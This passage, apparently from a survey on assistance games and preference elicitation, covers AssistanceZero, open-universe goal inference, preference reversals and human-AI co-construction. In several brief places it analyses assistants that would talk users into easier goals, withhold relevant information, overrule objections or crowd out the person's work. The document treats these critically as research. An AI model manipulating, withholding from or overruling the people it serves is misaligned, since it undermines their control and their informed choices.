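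Shah, Freire and colleagues made the general case for a single stage in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits them with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. The hotel example suggests why. If learning ends while the probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.4, a two-stage system can only book the far hotel, with an expected value of 6.8. An assistant that expects to learn more can choose a cancellable room, or put off asking about breakfast until it has found a hotel where the answer matters.

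These comparisons assume that the two players coordinate well. The best pair of policies is the one they would choose if they could agree on both before the person saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the person, and they leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

### AssistanceZero: helping people build houses

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work used games with around ten or fewer possible preferences. Its own game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point. Some jobs, such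 as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while decoration requires a lot.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and lost points for getting most of its early placements wrong. Even the best adjusted version built only 7% of the house. Some of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

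AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the winning conditions. The assistant isn't given the plan or the person's next action, so its neural network learns to predict the probability of each block type at each location and of each action the person could take. The search then uses these predictions to simulate moves. With the same simulated partner as PPO, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the partner's block placements and removals from 200 to 158.

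Designing the simulated partner required as much care as designing the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people. Simulated partners trained only to maximise reward built about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people built 25%. Partners trained only to imitate people were more realistic move by move, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. A partner that combined imitation with planning matched people's pace, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

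They compared it with two assistants modelled on common ways of training language models. One predicted the person's next actions and carried out those it was confident about, much like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same model and learned to imitate a human expert assistant. All three assistants worked with the partner that combined imitation and planning.

| Assistant | House completed | Partner's actions | Share built by assistant |
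|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed participants. For example, when it had built the walls one row too high and the person broke one block of the extra row, it removed the rest.

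The comparison somewhat favours AssistanceZero. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, whereas AssistanceZero had unlimited practice in simulation. The researchers also didn't include a baseline trained on human ratings, the usual last stage for chat models, because they saw no sensible way to rate a single step left or up. The results are good evidence that an assistant can infer a finished plan from someone's actions, but they don't cover people who are still deciding what to build, because the researchers gave participants the house to build.

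Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, one model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the task was done at the end. The assistant would have an incentive to ask about ambiguous requests, and less incentive to make poor work look finished, because the judge would have access to the hidden task.

### Open-universe games: goals in plain language that can change

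Everything so far assumes that θ stays fixed and comes from a set the designer can describe in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, by Ma, Qu and colleagues, drops both assumptions. In an *Open-Universe Assistance Game*, a set of plain-language goals replaces the single θ, and their number and content can change at every step. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, then add "no dairy". Goals leave the set once the items in the cart satisfy them.

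The reward is the number of active goals that have been satisfied. This is simple, but it gives every goal the same weight. If the goals are the right flavour, the right size and no dairy, a cake made with butter could still satisfy two out of three, even though someone with a milk allergy couldn't safely eat it.

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because a person might express an unlimited number of goals. GOOD, the group's method, approximates a solution by prompting a language model to do each step. After every round of dialogue, the model proposes new or revised sets of goals, including some the person has only implied, removes those that no longer seem likely, and ranks the rest. The action module, also a language model, takes as input which sets are likely enough to act on and which are still doubtful, then either acts or continues the conversation. Language models often settle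 on an early assumption in a long conversation and fail to recover, and keeping an explicit list of goal sets is meant to help with this.

One version of GOOD asks the model for the most likely set. The other compares the candidate sets in pairs. A clear winner gets two points added to its win score, α, and the loser gets two added to its loss score, β. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets one point added to α, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one added to β. GOOD then models each set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard model for an unknown rate, with mean α/(α + β). A set with three clear wins and one clear loss has α = 6, β = 2 and a mean of 0.75. The method acts on sets with a high enough mean and a low enough variance.

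The variance in this example is about 0.021. Doubling the number of comparisons with the same proportion of wins would reduce it to about 0.011, even if the person had said nothing new. The variance measures how consistently the model ranks the listed candidates, but it does not show whether the right goal is missing from them.

The researchers' test of ranking alone shows the same weakness. They took 30 multiple-choice questions and wrote four versions of each of the five answers, giving the model 20 candidates per question. Pairwise comparison picked the correct answer every time, while more direct prompts did so 56–63% of the time. The researchers then had a model generate ten candidates per question, which might not include the right answer. The accuracy of pairwise comparison fell to 33.3%, the same as answering from a summary of the question and slightly below the 36.7% from answering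 the full question. Pairwise comparison worked very well when the right answer was among the candidates, but it had no advantage when the candidates had to be generated first, as they must be in a real conversation.

The main tests compared GOOD with agents that planned from the full conversation or a summary of it, using simulated users with written profiles in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat these baselines on the final result, at a modestly higher cost per round. This is a lenient standard, because someone deploying the system would have to choose the configuration beforehand. The differences were larger for robotics and coding than for groceries, where many carts would suit the same profile.

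A language model did the scoring, and Ma and colleagues checked its scores against those of human raters recruited online. The correlation was 0.99 for the contents of the grocery cart and 0.85 for the robot's actions. This small check covered parts of two domains, used simplified rubrics and profiles, and left out coding. The raters were also judging how well a result fitted somebody else's written profile, so their agreement with the model doesn't show that either would agree with a person judging results against their own goal.

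GOOD's largest advantage was in interpretability, which measures whether a reader can trace each action to the system's beliefs about the goal. The researchers say they expected this gap because the score penalises any system that displays no goals, and the baselines display none. A readable list of goals would still help someone who wants to correct it, but the researchers leave testing this with people to future work.

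### What an assistant can learn over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a different kind of change, in which the same person and assistant play repeatedly and the preference may be new each time. In each round, the person sees the current preference and sends a signal through an action. The assistant sees only that action, responds, and then learns what reward the pair earned. Neither knows at first what the other's actions mean, so they have to develop a shared code over the rounds.

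The researchers describe learning methods for both players and compare their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Over enough rounds, the players are guaranteed an average of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's reward. The person's method rarely changes its code, and the assistant's method adapts quickly when it does. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the remaining shortfall from the 63% level takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree beforehand on how to announce code changes.

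No efficient method can guarantee more than 63%, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. With only ten possible signals, the assistant can give at most ten different responses. Designing the best code therefore means choosing the ten responses that together suit as many preferences as possible, which is a version of a covering problem known to be hard.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be settled before play begins. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two signals, and the assistant scores a point when it identifies the preference correctly. The best fixed code in hindsight is right at least two-thirds of the time. If each new preference can depend on earlier rounds, an adversary can always choose one that the players have at most a one-half chance of identifying. On average, they then score at least a sixth of a point per round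 less than the best fixed code, however long they play.

This is a worst-case result: no method can guarantee that it will keep up with every way preferences might respond to experience. Learning may still work for ordinary changes, such as a traveller wanting a quieter room after a bad night. The positive guarantee is also limited, because it applies only when the person follows the prescribed method and the assistant sees the true reward after each round.

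### Settling the goal in one move

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which a single action can reveal the goal. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks already stacked, shape A needs two more at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

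Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people simply do what the task requires expects this move from everyone who wants A and from half of those who want B. Its probability for A rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and again completes B. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below one-third for A, even a perfectly rational person has no move that gets them A.

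A *pragmatic* robot assumes that the person is *pedagogic*, meaning that they choose moves to be informative. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because only B needs one there and the move would be unambiguous. The robot therefore infers A from a block at the side. If people reliably reason this way, one move reveals the goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. They also give a quick procedure for checking whether a game meets these conditions.

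The pragmatic robot's advantage depends on people signalling their goal in the way it expects. A shape scores 2 for two correct placements and 0 for one correct and one incorrect. With the same starting probability of 0.25, the robot that takes actions literally scores an average of 1.5, since it always completes B. The pragmatic robot scores 2 with people who signal. But if people who want B place their block at the side half the time, as they reasonably might, the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape in those cases and its average falls to 1.25, below the literal robot's. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of sensitivity, but reply that the pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. This is persuasive for someone who has learned the convention, but a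 first-time user may discover it only after the robot builds the wrong shape.

### When the assistant is confident or mistaken

An assistant in these games defers to the person because it might otherwise do the wrong thing by their standards, so it has less reason to defer as its uncertainty falls. If p is the probability that the traveller wants to spend least, booking the far hotel at once is worth 2 + 8p, and letting a perfectly reliable traveller approve or reject it first is worth 9 + p. Deferring therefore gains 7(1 − p). This is 2.8 at the original estimate of 0.6, but only 0.35 at 0.95 and 0.07 at 0.99, where the inconvenience of almost any interruption would outweigh the gain.

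A confident assistant may even overrule an objection. Suppose it believes that travellers give the wrong answer one time in five. At p = 0.6, an objection to the far hotel makes the assistant switch. At p = 0.95, the same objection lowers p only to 0.83. The near hotel becomes the better booking only when p falls below 7/13, so the assistant keeps the far one.

Supporters of the model can defend overruling the traveller on the grounds that it serves them better on average if the assistant's probabilities are right. But the assistant uses the same probabilities to decide whether it needs correcting. If travellers actually object by mistake only one time in fifty, the probability after an objection should be 0.28, and the assistant should have switched. A wrong assumption about silence causes a similar problem. The refundable reservation was worth 8.8 on the assumption that every dissatisfied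 traveller would notice it. If only half do, it is worth 7.8, which is less than asking, but an assistant that keeps the original assumption will still take silence as certain approval.

The assumption that the person knows θ can also be wrong. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who discover what they like only by trying things. They found that an assistant could often help, but that one that ignored the person's learning could be worse than no assistant. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan wrote that it is "very weird" for the standard game to assume people know their own reward. He added that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the 2019 paper, mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. AssistanceZero and GOOD have weakened the complaint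 about scale, but AssistanceZero still assumes that the person knows the goal.

Several designs try to make an assistant's deference less fragile. An assistant can stop acting when the person's behaviour fits none of its hypotheses. In the navigation experiment, the robot did best when it assumed the person was only moderately close to optimal, because a robot that assumes perfection cannot distinguish many of the rewards that could explain the same path. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the problem by basing their simulated partner on recordings of people, although the recordings covered only five builders, too few to represent everyone.

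Other designs depend less on the assistant's beliefs. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) has the assistant advise and leaves the decision to the person, who can ignore bad advice. A system that acts in the person's place has to be more cautious, since it cannot count on them to catch its mistakes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains the assistant to increase the influence of the person's actions on what happens, without inferring a goal. A designer could also make every cancellation binding, whatever the assistant believes. This would protect the traveller who objects to the far hotel, but through a rule imposed on the game rather than through the assistant's uncertainty.

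### Why an assistance game is not yet a negotiation

In an assistance game, the reward, described by a parameter θ, belongs to the person. The assistant may be unsure what θ is, but it has no say in what θ should be. It could still ask a traveller, "Shall we look for the cheapest room within a ten-minute walk?" In the standard game, though, this question is valuable only if it reveals θ or leads to a room that scores better under θ. The traveller's reply changes the assistant's belief about θ but not θ itself.

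Open-Universe Assistance Games come closer, because the person's goals can change during the conversation. But GOOD uses a language model both to guess what those goals are and to select which guesses to keep. The person doesn't have to accept a goal before the assistant acts on it. The formal model also doesn't distinguish a goal the person adopted for good reasons from one the assistant talked them into, since satisfying either gives the same reward.

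Ferguson and Allen's dialogue system, by contrast, could propose its own budget and decline to make a joint commitment. An assistant in an assistance game has no objective apart from the person's, so it would decline only if it calculated that declining served them better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest extending their game to cases where the assistant also holds private information. An assistant that knew of a cheap guesthouse next to the venue could then contribute that information, but the traveller's preference would still be the only standard for judging its help.

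## Whether people have a settled goal before the conversation

Preference elicitation and the standard assistance game both assume that the user's preference exists before the assistant asks about it. The case for negotiation depends largely on denying this. If people form part of a goal during the exchange, the assistant can't elicit a complete goal at the start, and its questions and suggestions help determine what the goal becomes.

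### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences while choosing comes from experiments in which they rank the same two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks. Economic theory assumes *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found violations of this assumption in three experiments with 261 male students, reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*.

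Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a later version that the two of them ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players chose between two bets and afterwards named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, with chips worth 25 cents, the bets were:

- the P bet, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
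- the $ bet, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets have an expected value of 9 chips, and players chose them about equally often, but they set a higher selling price on the $ bet about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. Someone who keeps acting on both that choice and those prices can lose money indefinitely. They pay their high price for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet they prefer, sell that at their lower price, and start again.

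Carelessness does not explain the pattern well. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 all three times, yet had bid 400 points for the first bet every time and between 500 and 650 for the second. His answers were consistent within each method, and he told the interviewer he was satisfied with them. In 1979 two economists, Grether and Plott, set out to discredit the finding. The reversals persisted in their experiments, which they had designed around thirteen possible objections, including that psychologists had run the earlier studies.

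The usual explanation is that the form of the question affects which features people attend to. A person setting a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two instead of cash.

The effect also appears without gambling. In one study, 67% of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. The researchers used these values to infer which programme each person would have chosen at the original figures, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. People who are choosing look for a good reason, such as saving lives, while people who are filling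 in a figure have to weigh lives against money.

If a traveller ranks two hotels differently depending on the question asked, neither ranking is obviously the real preference.

Supporters of elicitation can reasonably reply that reversals show only that at least one way of asking fails to report a stored ranking. The ranking might still exist, and an assistant that knew how each question distorts the answers could correct for it. Two findings help this view. In a 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 10% of reversals came from circular preferences and 90% came from differences between the two methods of asking. Other researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This second result fits the view that the traders discovered what they had wanted all along, but it also fits the view that they built a consistent preference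 because inconsistency was penalized.

Slovic also limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The experimenters only asked questions and never proposed or argued for a different bet. Preference reversals are therefore evidence against taking elicited answers at face value, but they don't show that a partner who also made proposals would do better.

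### Building preferences with an analyst

If the method of asking shapes the preference, the person asking could try to shape it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended this in 1993 for surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect wetlands or clean air. They wanted survey designers to work as "architects" building a defensible value rather than "archaeologists" uncovering an existing one.

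Multi-criteria decision aiding, a branch of operational research, had a similar view of the analyst's job. The analyst helps a person or organisation choose among options that do well on some criteria and badly on others, such as a cheap route for a road and a quiet one. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), Bernard Roy argued that the field's models can hardly be said to describe a reality independent of the observer. In a passage quoted in Greco's lecture slides, Roy describes the aim as building a "set of keys" that lets the people involved make progress in line with their own objectives and values.

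A town council, for example, may not have decided how much extra noise it would accept to save a million euros. It can try a figure, see which route comes out best, and revise the figure if the result seems wrong. The analyst suggests criteria and points out conflicts, and the council decides which trade-offs it can defend. Roy (2010), in *Two conceptions of decision aiding*, contrasts this constructivist conception with a positivist one but considers them compatible. The same analyst can measure the noise as a fact and also help the council form a view of how much it matters.

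A constructed preference has no earlier preference to match, so Slovic judges it by the quality of the process that produced it, which should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He also reports a warning from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who explains the options helps construct the patient's preference, and has to do so without dominating the patient. An AI system that proposes goals also helps construct people's preferences, and it can steer them too.

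### Values that do not fit on one scale

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to treating preferences as the basic target even when people have thought them through. Their first objection is to completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options or judge them equal. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better and yet not consider them equal. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 for either one would settle the choice, but it would hardly do so here.

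Tan and colleagues call such a pair a *preferential gap*. A utility function cannot represent one, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistant that maximised a utility function could therefore steadily push the person towards one country based on a ranking they had never made.

Defenders of completeness argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because a trader could lead the person through a series of swaps to something worse than what they started with. Thornley and Petersen have shown that a person can avoid this by refusing any option they like less than one they turned down earlier. Tan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require complete preferences, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

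Their second objection is that preferences come from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. They model a decision in three stages:

1. *Evaluate*: the traveller judges each hotel separately for thrift, for rest and for the chance of meeting colleagues.
2. *Commensurate*: the traveller works out how much each of these counts on this trip, if they can.
3. *Decide*: the traveller picks a hotel using whatever ranking the second stage produced.

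The second stage can produce a different ranking on another trip, or no ranking at all. A system that records only the final choice may apply it to a trip where the traveller's reasons no longer hold. Under this model, reversals may happen because different questions can bring different reasons to mind.

Tan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with norms for its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. On their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows the person's preferences for certain. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, leaves room for the person's values to change, and may refuse to harm others. It would explain to the would-be emigrant what each choice involves and leave the decision to them. The assistant still learns what people prefer, but it uses this knowledge to help them well instead of trying to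 maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.

Under these norms, the assistant should let values change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Their critique is also narrower than its title suggests, because they accept a single numerical reward for tasks such as buying groceries, planning travel and doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against price. By that standard, the utilities in the hotel example are a fair simplification.

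### Goals that emerge from the work

A stronger claim comes from Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*. They argue that some tasks will need human participation however capable AI systems become, because people settle what would count as success only by doing the task. They call the standard of success at round t the target, Gₜ. Ordinary optimisation keeps the first target, G₀, and improves the work until it meets that target. In their model the target can change too:

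Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Hₜ is the whole history of the exchange, including every draft and reaction, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next target. They distinguish three ways in which a target can emerge:

- It is *revealed* when the person already had it but could not express it. A researcher may know the main contribution of a paper and recognise the right wording only after seeing several drafts.
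- It is *refined* when a vague aim becomes specific. "A persuasive paper" might come to mean one that is clear, rigorous and accessible.
- It is *constituted* when the standard itself changes. A designer who began with a minimalist look may see some alternatives and decide that accessibility matters more.

An obvious objection is that the target existed before the conversation, hidden from the assistant and perhaps from the person. Fourati and colleagues accept this for many revealed targets. They think the objection is weaker for refined targets, which begin only as a broad direction, and weaker still for constituted targets, where the person replaces one standard with another.

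A very capable system might instead predict how the user's goal would change and immediately produce what they would eventually want. Suppose a user asks for an image of a modern coffee shop, and the system correctly predicts that after an hour of comparing pictures they would prefer a warm neighbourhood café. If it shows them the café image at once, they may reject it because they haven't made the comparisons that would lead them to want it.

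Fourati and colleagues add a mathematical argument that such predictions can fail. In their example, a target switches between two values with a fixed probability each round, for reasons nobody can observe in advance. If that probability is 5%, even an ideal predictor has at most a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of forecasting all 100 rounds correctly.

This overstates the problem for an assistant, which needs to know only the final target. After ten rounds, the ideal predictor has a 60% chance of getting the whole sequence right and a 67% chance of naming the final target. After 100 rounds, it can do no better than about 50% on the final target, but an assistant could wait and ask. The switches happen at random, regardless of what the assistant does. The example shows that a target can be unpredictable, which is a reason to ask late. It does not show that the interaction forms the target.

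The hardest case for Fourati and colleagues is a system that predicts the café and also explains the choice so well that the user accepts it immediately. They reply that the explanation has achieved what the longer exchange would have, so co-construction has been "compressed into a single persuasive exchange". This protects the theory but weakens its claim that people must participate. If one convincing message counts as joint construction, that claim could be true even when all people do is agree.

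### Negotiation as elicitation with a richer model

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that they apply only to the simplest form of elicitation. A designer who thinks goals change can give the assistant a probability for each change, P(gₜ₊₁ | gₜ, aₜ), where gₜ is the current goal and aₜ is the assistant's latest question or proposal. Open-Universe Assistance Games already let goals change during the conversation. Fourati and colleagues concede that a system could represent the probabilities of all the paths a target might take, even if it could not tell which one would occur.

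Preference elicitation can also allow for incomplete preferences, where a person cannot compare some of the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an assistant that learns from a person's choices. If the person has to choose between options they cannot compare, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an assistant that assumes they can compare every option will mistake this for irrationality. The paper proposes dropping that assumption and continuing to learn from preferences. An assistant could then learn, correctly, that a traveller cannot rank two hotels, but it would still have to book one of them or help the traveller find a reason to choose.

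The reply is right about representation, but a model of changing goals also needs a rule for which goal to serve. Take a traveller who wants to be rested and near the venue, and an assistant that could talk them into caring only about price. With the utilities from the hotel example, and assuming that they are comparable between goals, the results are:

| What the assistant does | Hotel booked | Utility by the starting goal | Utility by the final goal |
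|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the goal alone | Near | 9 | 9 |
| Talks the traveller into caring only about price | Far | 2 | 10 |

An assistant that maximised satisfaction with the final goal would persuade the traveller to change goals, because the new goal is easier to satisfy. Serving the starting goal prevents this, but can still give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose another traveller wants to spend as little as possible and doesn't know about an eight o'clock talk that would make them prefer the near hotel. If the assistant says nothing and books the far hotel, the result is worth 10 by either goal. If it mentions the talk and books the near hotel, the result is worth 4 by the starting goal and 9 by the final one. Under either rule, the assistant would not mention the talk, although the traveller would presumably want to know about it.

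An AI system can handle the second traveller by serving the goal people would have if they were better informed. Tan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because it works when people learn facts or think harder but not when their values change without becoming more or less informed.

A supporter of elicitation can still say that the traveller has a fixed preference about the process, such as "tell me anything relevant, but don't try to sell me anything", which the assistant can elicit and then follow when it negotiates. But this still assumes that the traveller has a settled preference before the conversation, now about the process. Few travellers have a settled view on the order in which an assistant should show them hotels, even though the order might affect what they end up wanting.

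Tan and colleagues point out that a utility function can explain any behaviour if there are no limits on its form. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, one such function assigns a value of 1 to exactly that sequence and does not predict what the shopper will buy next. An observer can therefore always describe a negotiation afterwards as the pursuit of a fixed preference, but this helps an assistant only if the assistant could have learned the preference beforehand.

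Negotiation and elicitation coincide when the person can rank all the relevant outcomes, knows the available options and their consequences, and would keep the same ranking however the conversation went. A proposal is then just another way to ask what they prefer. If the person has stable preferences but lacks information, a proposal can also inform them, as when the assistant mentions a cheap guesthouse next to the venue. The two approaches differ when the person has no ranking yet, or when different but equally reasonable conversations would leave them with different goals. In those cases, the assistant cannot use the resulting preference to justify its choice of conversation.

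Fourati and colleagues suggest an experiment to look for such cases, though they have not run it. Researchers could show experts with similar aims different sequences of draft charts, then record which chart each expert chooses and how their criteria change. If elicitation describes the task correctly, the final criteria should depend mostly on each expert's initial criteria. If they depend on the sequence, that would be evidence against a fixed-goal model, although ordinary changes of mind could produce a similar pattern.

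### Which tasks fall on which side

| Task | What is open at the start | Approach that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refund under a written policy | Facts about the product and the customer | Apply the policy, asking or inspecting where necessary |
| Hotel for a work trip | How the person weighs price against comfort | Elicitation, with proposals where the person lacks information |
| Wording a contribution the researcher has in mind | How to express it | Elicitation, using drafts |
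| Designing an interface | Which qualities matter most | Negotiation until the priorities settle |
| Choosing a research question, or whether to emigrate | What would count as a good result | Negotiation, with the decision left to the person |

In the refund example from Benavoli and colleagues, a retailer can pay at once, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. The policy already determines who should get a refund, so the retailer only has to find out whether the product is defective and the customer truthful. For a €10 item with €2 shipping paid by the retailer, inspection is worthwhile when more than one claim in five is false, assuming the retailer's only other loss comes from refunding false claims.

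Choosing a research question is different because learning the facts can change the researcher's goal. In an example from Fourati and colleagues, a researcher sets out to build a more accurate classifier for plant diseases. Midway, they find that the benchmark is too easy to distinguish good classifiers from mediocre ones, and decide to build a better test instead. If asked at the outset how much accuracy they wanted, the researcher would have given an honest answer that soon became irrelevant.

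A settled goal can also emerge or become unsettled during a task. Once a designer has settled on accessibility, an AI system can do much of the routine implementation alone. The goal of a refund decision can become unsettled when a loyal customer returns a defective gift two days after the deadline. The retailer then has to decide what the deadline is for, which may not be in the written policy.

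## Working out the objective and the solution together

A designer might come to favour accessibility only after seeing some alternatives. Each draft is then an attempt at the solution, and the designer's reaction to it helps determine what a good solution would be. *Objective co-construction* means forming the standard for judging a solution jointly, during the work.

*Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for working out the objective and the solution together, called Human–AI Co-Construction (HAI-Co²). This position paper illustrates the framework with a worked example but does not measure whether it improves results. The framework is meant for expert work, such as writing software or the related-work section of a research paper. It treats the expert and the AI system as equal partners. The expert knows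 the context and what the people involved need, while the system can search large amounts of information and run tools such as compilers. The framework is not meant for simple problems, for games such as chess, where a computer can check the whole objective, or for jobs such as clearing an inbox, where a person would rather stay in charge and delegate pieces.

Dutta and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. The first is that AI systems cannot reliably do such work alone. Their examples come from GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model that ignored explicit instructions and broke one feature while changing another. Newer systems have weakened this argument. The second reason is that the expert often cannot state the exact objective at the start, which would remain true even if the system became much better at programming.

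### A space of drafts and a utility that changes

HAI-Co² treats the work as a search through a *construction space*, X, which contains every candidate solution, finished or not. For software, X could be all possible Python programs. That set is too large to search one program at a time, so the framework uses a series of spaces, X₀, X₁, …, X_J, ordered from most abstract to most concrete. Here, X₀ contains descriptions in ordinary language, X₁ diagrams of a program's parts and their connections, and X₂ the programs themselves.

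An abstraction map, fⱼ: Xⱼ → Xⱼ₋₁, links each candidate to the single, more abstract candidate it implements, and fⱼ⁻¹(x′) is the set of all candidates that implement x′. This formalizes underspecification, since one description can lead to many different programs and moving down a level involves choices that the description leaves open. The levels let the expert deal with underspecification where it is easiest, since deleting an item from a list of modules takes far less effort than removing that module from finished code.

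Each candidate x has a utility at time t on several criteria:

uᵗ(x) = (u₁ᵗ(x), …, u_Kᵗ(x))

A rule then combines these criteria into one number, the utility Uᵗ(x). Some criteria are hard constraints, such as whether a program runs, and others are soft, such as how much memory it uses. Neither partner can state the utility outright, so the system estimates it from what the expert says and does. It keeps improving this estimate while searching for candidates that score well on it.

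In the standard assistance game, the preference θ belongs to the person and never changes. Here, Uᵗ can also include the system's views on what makes a solution good, and it changes as the two partners revise their aims. The hotel example can illustrate this if we treat its two columns of utilities as scores for thrift and rest, and add a guesthouse next to the venue that scores 8 on both. At first the traveller gives thrift 90% of the weight. After the assistant shows all three places on a map and mentions an eight o'clock talk, the traveller lowers that weight to 40%.

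| | Thrift | Rest | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far hotel | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Near hotel | 4 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Guesthouse | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The far hotel drops from first place to last, and the guesthouse becomes the best choice. An assistant that had asked for the weights at the start and taken no further input would have booked the far hotel.

Dutta and colleagues do not specify how Uᵗ changes to Uᵗ⁺¹, so their notation, like that of Open-Universe Assistance Games, does not distinguish a change made for good reasons from one produced by mere persuasion. They recognise that this leaves room for manipulation and suggest safeguards, such as a second agent that monitors the first.

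At each step, the system chooses its next action from a record of the drafts so far, the context and what it has learned about the expert's preferences. It might revise the draft, move to another level or ask a question. The expert can compare two candidates, comment in plain language or edit a draft directly. Edits are especially informative. If the expert deliberately changes x into x′, Uᵗ(x′) is presumably higher than Uᵗ(x), and the difference between the two drafts indicates what the expert values. Dutta and colleagues observe that a chat model treats an edited draft as just more text to read. Their framework also requires a protocol defining what each side may ask and answer, though they do not specify formal moves for accepting or rejecting a new goal.

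### Building a double-pendulum program

The worked example begins with a user who wants Python software that simulates a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Every part of the system uses GPT-4 Turbo with its own prompt.

1. The system writes two specifications, one with seven modules and one with five.
2. The user chooses the longer one, deletes its modules for utilities and for configuration, and adds one for error handling and logging.
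3. The system turns these actions into written preference rules, such as "The user prefers to exclude the Utilities Module from the software design."
4. It writes two new specifications that take account of the rules, and the user picks one.
5. It draws four diagrams of possible programs that fit this specification and runs a tournament, in which the language model compares diagrams in pairs until two remain.
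6. It writes a program from each of the two diagrams. The user runs both, chooses the better one and can report errors or add requirements, which feed into the next round.

The objective changes at the second step. The request did not mention error handling, and the user added it after seeing a draft without it. The example doesn't show whether the user had wanted it all along and forgotten to say so.

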